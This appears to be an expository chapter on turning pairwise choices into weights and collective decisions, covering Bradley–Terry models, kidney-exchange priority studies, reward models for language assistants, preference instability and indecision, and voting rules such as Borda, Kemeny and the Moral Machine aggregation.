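| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Under these weights, a randomly selected participant would choose the first profile over the second with a probability of 1/1.236, or 81%. Drinking counted for more than cancer, since at either age a light drinker with cancer in remission ranks above a healthy heavy drinker. Age also counted heavily, but a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks still ranks above a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has cancer in remission.

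Ranking the profiles does not require a model. Halpern and colleagues show that if every option has its own score and judges see every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the options by the share of comparisons they win. Fitting the model also gives the sizes of the weights. However, a separate weight for each of the eight profiles cannot rank a 50-year-old, because none of the profiles has that age. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version with an effect for each attribute, but they used the separate weights in their simulations. They note that a real exchange would need more than two values for age.

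The program uses the weights only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others. Two patients receive a kidney either way, and the weights determine which type-B patient receives one. The program never treats two patients instead of three, whatever their weights, because the survey respondents did not compare different numbers of patients.

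The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each algorithm, assuming that half of the proposed matches would fall through. Both the standard algorithm and the one with weights matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at roughly that rate, but with the weights, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Although the weights only break ties, they made a large difference to pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms.

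Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights for real patients. The participants may not represent the general population, and people who set such weights should be able to ask experts about matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers take no position on whether the simulated effects count for or against giving some patients priority.

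### Why choice probabilities are not values

The top weight in the table is more than four times the second, but this does not show that treating a patient with the first profile is four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues consider that arguably the study's main limitation is its use of these weights as measures of social benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, all else being equal, the young patient is not necessarily nine times as valuable to society.

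The weights measure how reliably people choose one patient over another. If every judge found A very slightly better than B and nobody made a mistake, all of them would choose A, and no finite ratio of weights would be large enough to fit their choices. If the doctors in the earlier example took more care and halved the noise in their answers, the fitted gap between A and B would double. The odds of choosing A would rise from 4 to 16, and the share choosing A from 80% to 94%, even though the doctors had not changed their view of either patient.

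When judges disagree, the percentage choosing each option also doesn't show how strong their preferences are on average. If 70% of the choices favour B over C, every doctor might put B ahead by 0.85. Alternatively, half might put B ahead by 4.6 and choose B 99% of the time, while the other half put C ahead by 0.36 and choose B 41% of the time. B's average lead is about 2.1 in the second case. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled percentages cannot distinguish such cases under the usual models. They also describe possible remedies, such as collecting two comparisons from each person or asking people to pick the best of three options, but these require further assumptions. The time a person takes to answer may also indicate how strong the preference is.

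Freedman and colleagues accept that the weights need not be proportional to the importance of treating each patient. They suggest only that a profile with a higher fitted weight should presumably have a higher ideal weight. To test how much the sizes of the weights matter, they replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced ones, from 1 for the top profile to 0.993 for the bottom one, and reran the simulation. The results hardly changed, and other weights with the same order also made little difference. They conclude that the ranking is mainly responsible for the program's effect.

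The reply is convincing for the program they built but would not hold for every use of the weights. Even among ties, the order of the profiles does not always determine which set of swaps is chosen. Suppose one set treats one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom, and another treats two patients with the second profile. The fitted weights favour the first set, by 1.003 to 0.472, but the evenly spaced weights favour the second, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases evidently had little effect on the simulated totals. The sizes of the weights would matter much more often if the program also used them to choose between treating two patients and treating three.

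### Reward models for language assistants

Developers of language models use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which predict people's judgements of an assistant's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers train a language model to answer users' questions, train a reward model on people's choices between answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. This procedure is now part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks where a program can check the result. Most preference tuning still relies on Bradley–Terry models.

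Each item of training data contains a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and an answer that the judge rejected. The judge may be a person or another language model, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer together. Training adjusts the model to reduce

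loss = −log(1/(1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected))))

This loss is the negative of the earlier log-likelihood, so reducing it makes the judges' choices more probable under the model. If the preferred answer has a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17.

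Reward models differ from the kidney study mainly in how their features are chosen. Freedman and colleagues used three attributes that people found acceptable and left out race, so the program could not learn to use it directly, though they warn that hidden forms of bias could remain. Developers of a reward model do not normally list the relevant features in advance. Training determines which properties of the text affect the reward, and the judges might not defend some of them. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions judges who reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. The choice of pairs also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn a preferred format or when to refuse a request, but not the finer points of truthfulness.

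A reward model must also score answers that no judge has seen. Developers can test this by holding back some comparisons and counting how often the preferred answer gets the higher reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends this test, along with checks on the model's probabilities and on the behaviour that results from training. It also cautions against reading the raw reward as an absolute measure of quality. The reward has no fixed zero because judges compare answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A reward of 7 for an answer about medicine and 3 for an answer about cooking therefore does not show that the medical answer is better.

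If an assistant produces several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters. If developers use the rewards to retrain the assistant, the sizes of the gaps between them also matter, so the defence that worked for the kidney exchange does not apply. The standard training objective favours answers with high rewards but penalises large departures from the original model. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, retraining multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(k × the gap in reward), where k sets how strongly the rewards affect the assistant.

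Suppose the assistant originally gives two answers equally often, and judges prefer the first 80% of the time, which makes the gap 1.39. If k is 1, the retrained assistant gives the first answer four times as often as the second. If k is 3, it gives the first answer 64 times as often, so the second appears in 1.5% of these cases even though judges preferred it 20% of the time.

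## How far forced comparisons can be trusted

The fitted models turn people's answers into weights, so a program that uses the weights depends on how good the answers are. Most surveys ask each question once and require the person to choose one of two options. Designers take the choice as evidence of how the person wants the program to decide, which can be a mistake if the person would answer differently next week, or had no settled view and picked a patient only because the survey required it.

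### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these were repeated in every session, appearing once per session in the first study and twice in the second, with the patients and their features in a different order on the screen. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial.

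In the second study, participants gave their usual answer to the easy pairs at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they gave the other answer 12 to 14% of the time. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The two also differed in body weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. The answers to this pair split 53% to 47%, and participants gave their own usual answer 86% of the time on average. Some people always gave the same answer to a controversial pair, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

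These figures overstate how consistent the answers were, because a person's "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, not 50%. From the average and spread the researchers report, we can estimate that two answers by the same participant to the pair above would differ about a fifth of the time.

Haste does not seem to be the cause, because participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 for that pair. The number of differences between the patients does not explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. Consistency was most clearly linked to how close the decision was. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and found that, on the controversial pairs, people were more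 consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this link may be automatic, because inconsistent answers on a pair also bring its fitted scores closer together.

Random utility models already allow for wavering on close pairs, so wavering alone does not count against them. Weights that changed from day to day would be a bigger problem. To look for such changes, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same participant agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different participants agreed on 73.4%. When the researchers replaced the participants' answers with those of a fixed rule, the models agreed on 88.6%. They take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people changed how they decided. However, the fixed rule had no noise, so a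 person with constant weights and noisy answers would also have scored below 88.6%. The small gap between 79.6% and 73.4% should also be interpreted cautiously, because the models used to compare different participants were fitted to all of each participant's sessions and probably contained less fitting error.

Close pairs are the most useful for working out someone's weights, but people are also least consistent on them. For high-stakes decisions, Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days. Their participants were few, mostly in the United States, and had nothing at stake, so doctors might be more or less consistent.

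### What people say about their choices

Interviews give some idea of why answers change. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the US public to talk through their decisions about kidney patients. Ten applied thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per feature cannot represent. A rule that counts life-years only up to ten would be one example. Participants also simplified hard cases by ignoring some features or by giving each patient points for good attributes. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision. Four changed an opinion during the interview.

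A change of opinion and a random slip look the same in survey data, but designers should treat them differently. If a doctor first picks A and later picks B after thinking about what four more years of waiting does to a patient, the later answer should replace the earlier one. If the doctor was only tired, averaging the two makes more sense. The standard fitting procedure counts both answers equally in either case. Repeating the question can show that the answer changed, but designers would have to ask for reasons to find out why.

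The interviews also suggest that many people do not reach a firm answer. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) went back to the 20 transcripts and, with help from a language model, marked signs of indecision such as hedging, self-correction and explicit statements of difficulty. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in eight of the interviews they found signs on two or more of the three pairs. One participant, who had to choose between ten more years for a patient with a dependant and twenty for a patient without, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People also hedge in ordinary conversation, so the count probably overstates how many could not decide. Flanigan and Si also cite a later paper by Keswani's group, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), among the evidence that people find such comparisons hard or answer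 them inconsistently.

### The effect of a third option

People's choices can also depend on who else is on the list. Suppose a doctor must choose between A, B and a third patient who matches A on waiting and dependants but would gain 11 life-years instead of 12. Nobody who values life-years would pick the third patient over A. Now suppose the third patient instead matches B but has waited five years rather than six. If the doctor picks A from the first list and B from the second, no fixed set of weights explains both choices. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*. Adding a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one already on the list, makes people more likely to choose that existing option.

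Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, looked for the decoy effect in moral decisions. They always showed three options and moved the decoy between questions to see whether the same person switched. Their first ethical experiment copied a 1991 study of gambles. One question of that kind offers a 40% chance of $25, a 30% chance of $33 and, as the decoy, a 40% chance of $22. The ethical version replaced the gambles with rescue plans after a natural disaster, keeping the same probabilities and values. The pattern of reversals was nearly identical to that in the gambling study, where people switched in line with the decoy about 15 to 20% of the time.

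Hao and Lewis then tried other scenarios, including some whose attributes had no numbers, and found reversals of varying strength. Differences in how people ranked the attributes explain part of the variation, because an option acts as a decoy only for people who consider it worse.

Pairwise questions prevent an irrelevant third option from changing the answer, because they offer only two. A program that applies fixed weights is also unaffected, since each patient's score is the same whoever else is waiting. But researchers have suggested asking people to pick the best of three to learn how strong their preferences are, and this could bring the effect into the data. Pairwise questions can also hide how weak a judgement is. If a doctor's choice between A and B changes when an irrelevant patient joins the list, the answer to "A or B?" was probably not firm.

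### Priorities about the whole rule

Some people have good reason to care what the program does in other cases. Suppose each kidney that arrives this year could go to one patient from the north of a city or one from the south, and the northern patient would always gain slightly more life-years. One rule gives every kidney to the patient who gains more. Another does the same unless the north received the previous kidney, in which case the southern patient gets this one. If we ask about any pair without mentioning earlier kidneys, both rules favour the northern patient. Over 100 kidneys, the first rule gives the north all of them and the second gives it 50.

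A judge who wants an even split therefore cannot express that preference by answering questions about single pairs. Flanigan and Si prove this for a formal model in which a person has several priorities and each priority ranks whole decision rules. In an example adapted from theirs, there are only two kidneys in a year, and the judge gives a weight of 0.9 to splitting them evenly and 0.1 to life-years. The even-split score is 1 if each side of the city gets one kidney and 0 otherwise, and the life-years score is the share of kidneys that go north.

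| First kidney | Second kidney | Even split | Life-years | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| North | South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The judge is then asked who should get the first kidney. An even split requires it to go north if the second goes south, and south if the second goes north. These two considerations are equally strong and cancel out, so the judge decides on life-years alone and answers "north". The same reasoning gives "north" for the second kidney. A learning program would conclude that the judge cares only about life-years and send both kidneys north. That rule scores 0.10 by the judge's own priorities, when 0.95 was possible. A judge who cared only about life-years would give the same answers, so asking more questions of this type would not help.

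Milder versions of the priority can mislead the program too. Suppose a judge wants 55% of the kidneys to go north and 45% south, and measures the harm of missing these targets as the sum of the squared errors. Sending one kidney north instead of none reduces the harm by 0.6, and sending one instead of two reduces it by 0.4. A judge who averages over both possible destinations for the other kidney therefore leans north on each question, and the program again sends both kidneys north, although the judge wanted a nearly even split.

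The proof assumes that people give equal attention to everything the program might do elsewhere. A judge might answer "south" because they believe that the north usually wins, a belief the survey never recorded. Other priorities with the same structure include helping whoever is worst off in the long run and treating two patients alike if they differ only in, say, race. Flanigan and Si also show that the usual score-based models, including Thurstone's and Bradley–Terry, are exactly the special case in which nobody has such priorities or is ever undecided.

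The hospital could avoid this difficulty by asking people to compare whole rules instead of single decisions. Most people could easily say whether they prefer a 100–0 split or a 50–50 one. But 20 decisions between two patients allow more than a million rules, so nobody could compare them all. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. They have not yet tried this with real people, and the method would still require questions that go beyond single pairs whenever a priority cancels out completely, as the even split does here.

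### Letting people say that they cannot decide

The other, simpler remedy is to give people a third answer. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked 60 people 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They gave 62 others the same questions but also let them choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

Many people who chose the coin probably leaned toward one patient but did not think that their leaning should settle the matter. In the forced survey, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. If people chose the coin only when two patients seemed equally deserving, splitting the 275 coin answers evenly would give the same figure, but it gives 77%. Leaving out the coin answers gives 89%. To match the forced survey, about 71% of the coin answers would have to go to the more popular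 patient.

McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A program that learns from the forced answers would treat a difference of one drink a week as enough reason to decide who gets a kidney.

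In a second survey, 132 people each answered 40 questions with the coin available, and 106 of them used it at least once. The researchers tested several explanations against each person's answers. For 27% of the 106, the best predictor was the idea that people are undecided when two patients have similar scores. For another 21%, it was the idea that people are undecided when both patients have strong claims. Nobody's answers were best predicted by the idea that people refuse to choose unless one patient is ahead on every feature. A neural network that offered no explanation predicted best for 28%. The differences in accuracy were often small, and each person supplied only 20 answers for fitting and 20 for testing. Still, it would be unsafe to assume every coin answer means the same thing.

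Flanigan and Si used a simulation to estimate how much damage forced answers do. They created simulated people with five priorities, one for each of five features of a candidate, and drew 40 sets of true weights at random. Unlike an ordinary scoring model, theirs adds up the evidence for each option separately. If s₁ and s₂ are the weighted advantages of the two options, the person is

- indifferent if s₁ + s₂ is below 0.25
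- otherwise conflicted if the gap between s₁ and s₂ is less than 0.25 × (s₁ + s₂).

With the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the worst-to-best scale, patient A's advantages in life-years and dependants are worth 0.35, and patient B's advantage in waiting time is worth 0.30. The gap of 0.05 is less than a quarter of their total, 0.65, so the person is conflicted.

The learning program did not account for indecision and assumed that all answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. Simulated people who could not decide settled on an answer in one of three ways. In each case, the estimated weights were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. The researchers then used these weights to choose among five candidates and measured how much worse the choice was according to the true weights.

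| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible gap.

The two columns differ so much because wrong weights usually still pick the right candidate. When people fell back on their most important priority, the program gave it 0.13 too much weight on average. If it learns weights of 0.63, 0.22 and 0.15 for the kidney criteria instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A still comes first among A, B and C, so nothing is lost. But the same error can change the choice between other patients. If one patient scores 0.6 on life-years and 0 on the other two criteria, and another scores 0 on life-years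 and 1 on both of the others, the first wins by 0.378 to 0.37 under the learned weights. Under the true weights, the second wins by 0.5 to 0.3. The program's choice is therefore worse by 0.2, which is 20% of the largest possible gap. Such patients may be rare, but even when the average loss is low, the kidney can go to the wrong patient.

Coin tosses did less harm on average than following the top priority but more in the worst case. Coin tosses introduce random errors in the weights, which usually have little effect but can give too much weight to a feature that hardly matters to the person. Following the top priority exaggerates something the person does care about. Choosing candidates similar to oneself did the most harm on both measures because it pulled the weights towards the person's own characteristics, which may have nothing to do with their priorities.

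Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report indecision and gave the program a model that could use these reports. With both thresholds at 0.4, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%. The loss was 1.2% with forced answers, even when they followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and 1.8% when the program discarded undecided answers. A single "cannot decide" button worked almost as well as separate answers for conflict and indifference. The program could also learn the thresholds as it went along.

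Indecision is informative because it limits the weights from both sides. If a person prefers A in a forced comparison, we learn only that the case for A is probably stronger. If the person is conflicted at a threshold of 0.25, the weaker case must be at least 60% as strong as the stronger one, apart from noise. When people are allowed to be undecided, a firm answer is also more informative, because it means the weaker case is at most 60% as strong. The advantage disappeared at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about almost everything.

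The speed of learning also depends on how the program picks its questions. In the simulation, it chose the pairs whose answers would reduce its uncertainty the most, and a survey with random pairs might gain less. More importantly, every simulated person had fixed weights on known features and reported indecision honestly, apart from some noise. The participants in the repeated kidney surveys may not have had fixed weights at all. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might also press "cannot decide" to avoid the effort of thinking. A hospital could check for this by asking doctors to explain some of their undecided answers and seeing whether such answers become more common late in a long session.

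## Combining the rankings of many people or moral theories

### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose three doctors must agree on who gets the kidney. One considers only life-years and ranks the patients A, B, C. Another considers only waiting time and ranks them B, C, A. The third considers only dependants and ranks them C, A, B. They vote on each pair of patients.

| Pair | Life-years doctor | Waiting-time doctor | Dependants doctor | Majority |
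|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| A or C | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

Each doctor's ranking is transitive, but the majorities form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Whichever patient the hospital picks, two of the three doctors would prefer someone else. Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because the order of the votes then decides the result. If the doctors first choose between A and B and then compare the winner with C, C gets the kidney. If they start with B and C, A gets it.

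### Arrow's theorem and four ways around it

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of several voters into one ranking for the group, and listed conditions that such a rule should meet:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any combination of complete and transitive rankings.
- *Collective ordering*: the group's ranking is also complete and transitive.
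- *Pareto*: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single voter whose preferences always become the group's.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five conditions. Voting on each pair fails to give a collective ordering, as the example of the three doctors shows, and other rules fail other conditions.

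The *Borda count* gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it, and ranks the options by their total points. *Copeland's rule* ranks them by how many others they beat in a majority vote. *Kemeny's rule* selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise judgements. All three violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. A fourth method, instead of ranking the options, selects a *lottery* over them that no other lottery beats by majority. One lottery beats another if, when we draw an option from each, a randomly selected voter is more likely to prefer the first lottery's option.

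With the three doctors, Borda and Copeland produce a three-way tie, and Kemeny ties the doctors' own rankings because each contradicts four judgements. The unbeaten lottery gives every patient a one-third chance. The rules give different results when the majorities differ in size. Suppose three of nine doctors rank the patients A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 5 to 4, B beats C by 7 to 2 and C beats A by 6 to 3.

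| Rule | Result with nine doctors |
|---|---|
| Borda | B first with 11 points, A and C tied on 8 |
| Copeland | Three-way tie, with one win each |
| Kemeny | B, C, A, contradicting 10 judgements |
| Unbeaten lottery | A with probability 5/9, B 3/9, C 1/9 |

Kemeny's rule ranks B above A, although five of the nine doctors prefer A. If C is removed, A comes first, so the group's order of A and B depends on C. The lottery is most likely to pick A, whom Borda ranks joint last. B's Borda score comes mostly from the large win over C, which helps B little in the lottery because C is rarely drawn.

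Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which removing losing options changes the Borda winner. Half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Taking one voter from each half, x gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and y gets 1 + 4 = 5, so x wins. Without u and v, the rankings are x, y, w and y, w, x. Then x gets 2 points and y gets 3, so y wins, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. Copeland's rule also switches from x to y.

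The number of options that voters rank between x and y depends partly on who is on the list. A hospital that used Borda could therefore give the kidney to a different patient because two people with no chance of receiving it had joined the queue. A defender of Borda could say that the number also reflects something about how strongly voters feel, since the voters who prefer x put two options between x and y, while those who prefer y put only one.

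### The Moral Machine voting system

Noothigattu and colleagues built a voting system for a much larger group. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to Moral Machine, a website where people judge accidents involving a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Each session has 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes, such as killing the passengers or killing the pedestrians.

The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and the number of victims of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. They then fitted a separate Thurstone model to each visitor's choices, which gave each feature a weight, and averaged the weights across all visitors. When the program faces a new dilemma, it scores each outcome with the average weights and picks the one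 with the highest score.

The researchers averaged the 1.3 million models in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run them all. To check how much averaging changes the result, they compared it with a Borda vote on rankings sampled from the individual models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of tests with two outcomes and 95.1% of tests with ten.

These figures show that averaging approximates a vote among the models well, but the researchers could not test whether the models match what the visitors think, because nobody knows how the visitors would have voted on the new dilemmas. Each visitor answered about 14 questions, which is few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 voters, 30 questions per voter were enough to find the right winner only 74.6% of the time. More voters help, because some of their errors cancel. In the earlier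 simulation with ten features, doubling the voters to 40 raised the accuracy by five percentage points, to 89.3%. With over a million visitors, random errors may matter little, but errors that most visitors share would remain.

Longer surveys can produce better individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many of the staff, volunteers, donors and recipients who took part answered up to 100 questions, and the models of these participants predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

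### Why the common rules then agree

The program only adds up weighted features, but Noothigattu and colleagues use a theorem to justify calling this a vote. If the rankings come from a single Thurstone model, the option with the highest score wins, or at least ties for first place, under every voting rule that meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, it must treat all options alike, and an option must never lose because some voters ranked it higher. Borda, Copeland and most other common rules meet these conditions.

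The proof treats the averaged model as an imaginary electorate. Because the model includes random noise, it gives every possible ranking of the options a probability, which we can read as the share of voters with that ranking. Suppose x has a higher score than y. If we swap the two in any ranking that puts x above y, the new ranking cannot be more common than the original, because x has the higher score and the noise is equally large for every option. A rule that treats x and y alike and responds to support therefore gives no grounds for electing y and rejecting x.

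This also explains how the system avoids Arrow's theorem. The imaginary electorate's majorities always follow the order of the numerical scores, so they cannot form a cycle. The system therefore gives up Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain. With such an electorate, removing a losing option does not change the winner under Borda or Copeland, unlike in the example with five options.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, prove similar results for rules based on majorities. One of their conditions requires a rule that elects an option to also elect any option that beats or ties with it in a majority vote. Kemeny's rule and several others fail this condition in general, because of Condorcet's cycles, but if the model's majorities are transitive, many rules meet it and agree on a winner. They see this as an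 advantage for designers, who can justify a decision by citing the merits of many voting rules at once.

That justification is weaker than it looks, because the rules agree only about the imaginary electorate, not about the people who answered the survey. In the three-doctor example, each criterion can be scored from 0 for the worst patient to 1 for the best. Each doctor gives a weight of 1 to one criterion and 0 to the others, so every criterion has an average weight of one third, and the patients tie at 0.5. If the life-years doctor answers more consistently than the others, the fitted model treats that consistency as a stronger preference and might raise the doctor's weight on life-years to 1.2. A would then score highest, at 0.57, ahead of B at 0.53 and C at 0.50. Every common rule applied to the averaged model would elect A, although two of the three doctors still prefer C to A.

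### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its numbers suggest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population of two groups in which everyone in a group has the same weights. If we picture each group's weights as an arrow, the angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. They agree on every pair of options at 0° and disagree on every pair at 180°. The averaged weights form an arrow between the two. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, the minority wins a share of the disputed pairs equal to the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

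For a minority of 30%, their formula gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputed pairs that the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always gets less than 30%, and its share falls as the disagreement grows.

The result is worse if people misreport their weights. Suppose 70% of doctors care only about life-years and 30% care only about waiting time. If everyone reports their true weights, the average gives waiting time some influence. But the majority can claim that a long wait should count *against* a patient, by just enough to cancel the minority's vote, so that the average matches the majority's real view. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. It follows that in any stable outcome, where neither group could do better by changing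 its report, the majority wins every disputed case. If the groups are similar in size and almost opposed, no stable outcome exists.

Moral Machine visitors probably did not misreport their preferences strategically, because they chose between two outcomes at a time, did not know the average, and had little to gain. Misreporting is a more realistic worry for a small panel whose members know one another's views and whose patients are waiting for the organ. The results for honest voters do not involve misreporting, but they do assume that a proportional share is the right standard. Averaging still gives the minority more than a majority vote on each pair would, since the minority would lose every disputed case under majority voting.

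Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first, taking the median weight for each feature, removes an individual's incentive to lie, but with two such groups the majority always wins, even if everyone is honest. The second, *random dictatorship*, applies the weights of one randomly chosen person. Nobody has a reason to lie, and a 30% minority wins 30% of the disputed cases on average. Critics say that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else's views. The objection seems strongest if the program draws one person and uses those weights permanently. A hospital that drew a doctor at random for each kidney would come close to proportional results over many transplants, though whether a particular patient received a kidney would still depend partly on the draw.

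### Whether a vote can settle a moral question

A fair vote can still produce a morally bad decision. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data include gender and profession, and ask whether such features should help determine who lives and who dies. They defend voting as an approximation for cases where there are no agreed ethical principles to follow. The vote applies only when the car has no technical way left to avoid the accident and the law has not settled what to do. Designers could later add ethical principles and use the vote only where those principles give no answer.

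Another defence is that a group may judge better than any of its members because individual mistakes cancel out. This works for mistakes that point in different directions. If most voters share a prejudice against patients who drink, for example, averaging preserves it, and asking more people does not remove it.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that voting moves the moral choices into the design of the vote, since somebody must still decide who may vote, how to measure their views and which rule to use. For the nine doctors, Borda gives the kidney to B, while the lottery is most likely to give it to A, so choosing the rule partly determines who gets the kidney. Even the requirement to treat all voters alike is open to question, because a doctor who has examined the patients may deserve more say than someone who has only read a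 description of them.

Baum and Slavkovik also draw on Sen's argument that individuals should have the final word on some matters. If someone finds nudity wrong and wants their own phone to block such images, a vote among all the phone's users should not overrule them. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state the moral choices built into the voting procedure and keep them open to challenge, but they do not conclude that designers should abandon voting. The same standard seems right for the kidney program. A vote can be a reasonable way to settle a disagreement that nobody has settled by argument, but it does not show that the winning side is right.

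### Moral theories as voters

The voters can also be moral theories. Suppose a hospital's ethicist is unsure whether to maximise life-years or to respect the order of the queue. One response is to multiply the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, and add up the results. Baum and Slavkovik define such a rule for machines. It requires numerical values from every theory, but some theories only rank acts as better or worse. The values must also be on a common scale, or a theory with larger numbers would dominate.

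In *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016), the philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating moral theories as voters. Each theory ranks the options, and its vote counts in proportion to the agent's confidence in it. The agent then combines the rankings using the Borda count. Suppose the ethicist has 40% confidence in a theory that ranks the patients A, B, C, 35% in one that ranks them C, B, A, and 25% in one that ranks them B, C, A.

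| Patient | Borda score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.80 |
| B | 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 |
| C | 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95 |

The Borda count gives the kidney to patient B. Following only the most probable theory would give it to patient A, even though theories with a combined probability of 60% rank A last. The Borda count can find such a compromise from the rankings alone, without needing a measure of how much better one patient is than another under each theory.

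MacAskill prefers Borda to rules that always elect an option that beats every other by majority, when one exists. Under those rules, but not under Borda, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that ranks lower in that theory. One common objection to Borda, that voters can gain by misreporting their rankings, doesn't apply here because moral theories cannot vote tactically.

The main objection is that the result depends on how the agent divides up the options. Suppose the ethicist has 70% confidence in a theory that ranks the patients A, B, C and 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A. A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.3, so A wins. If the ethicist then splits "treat C" into "treat C in the morning" and "treat C in the afternoon", which are equally good under both theories, A beats three options under the more probable theory and scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. B beats two options under that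 theory and three under the other, and scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3, so B now wins.

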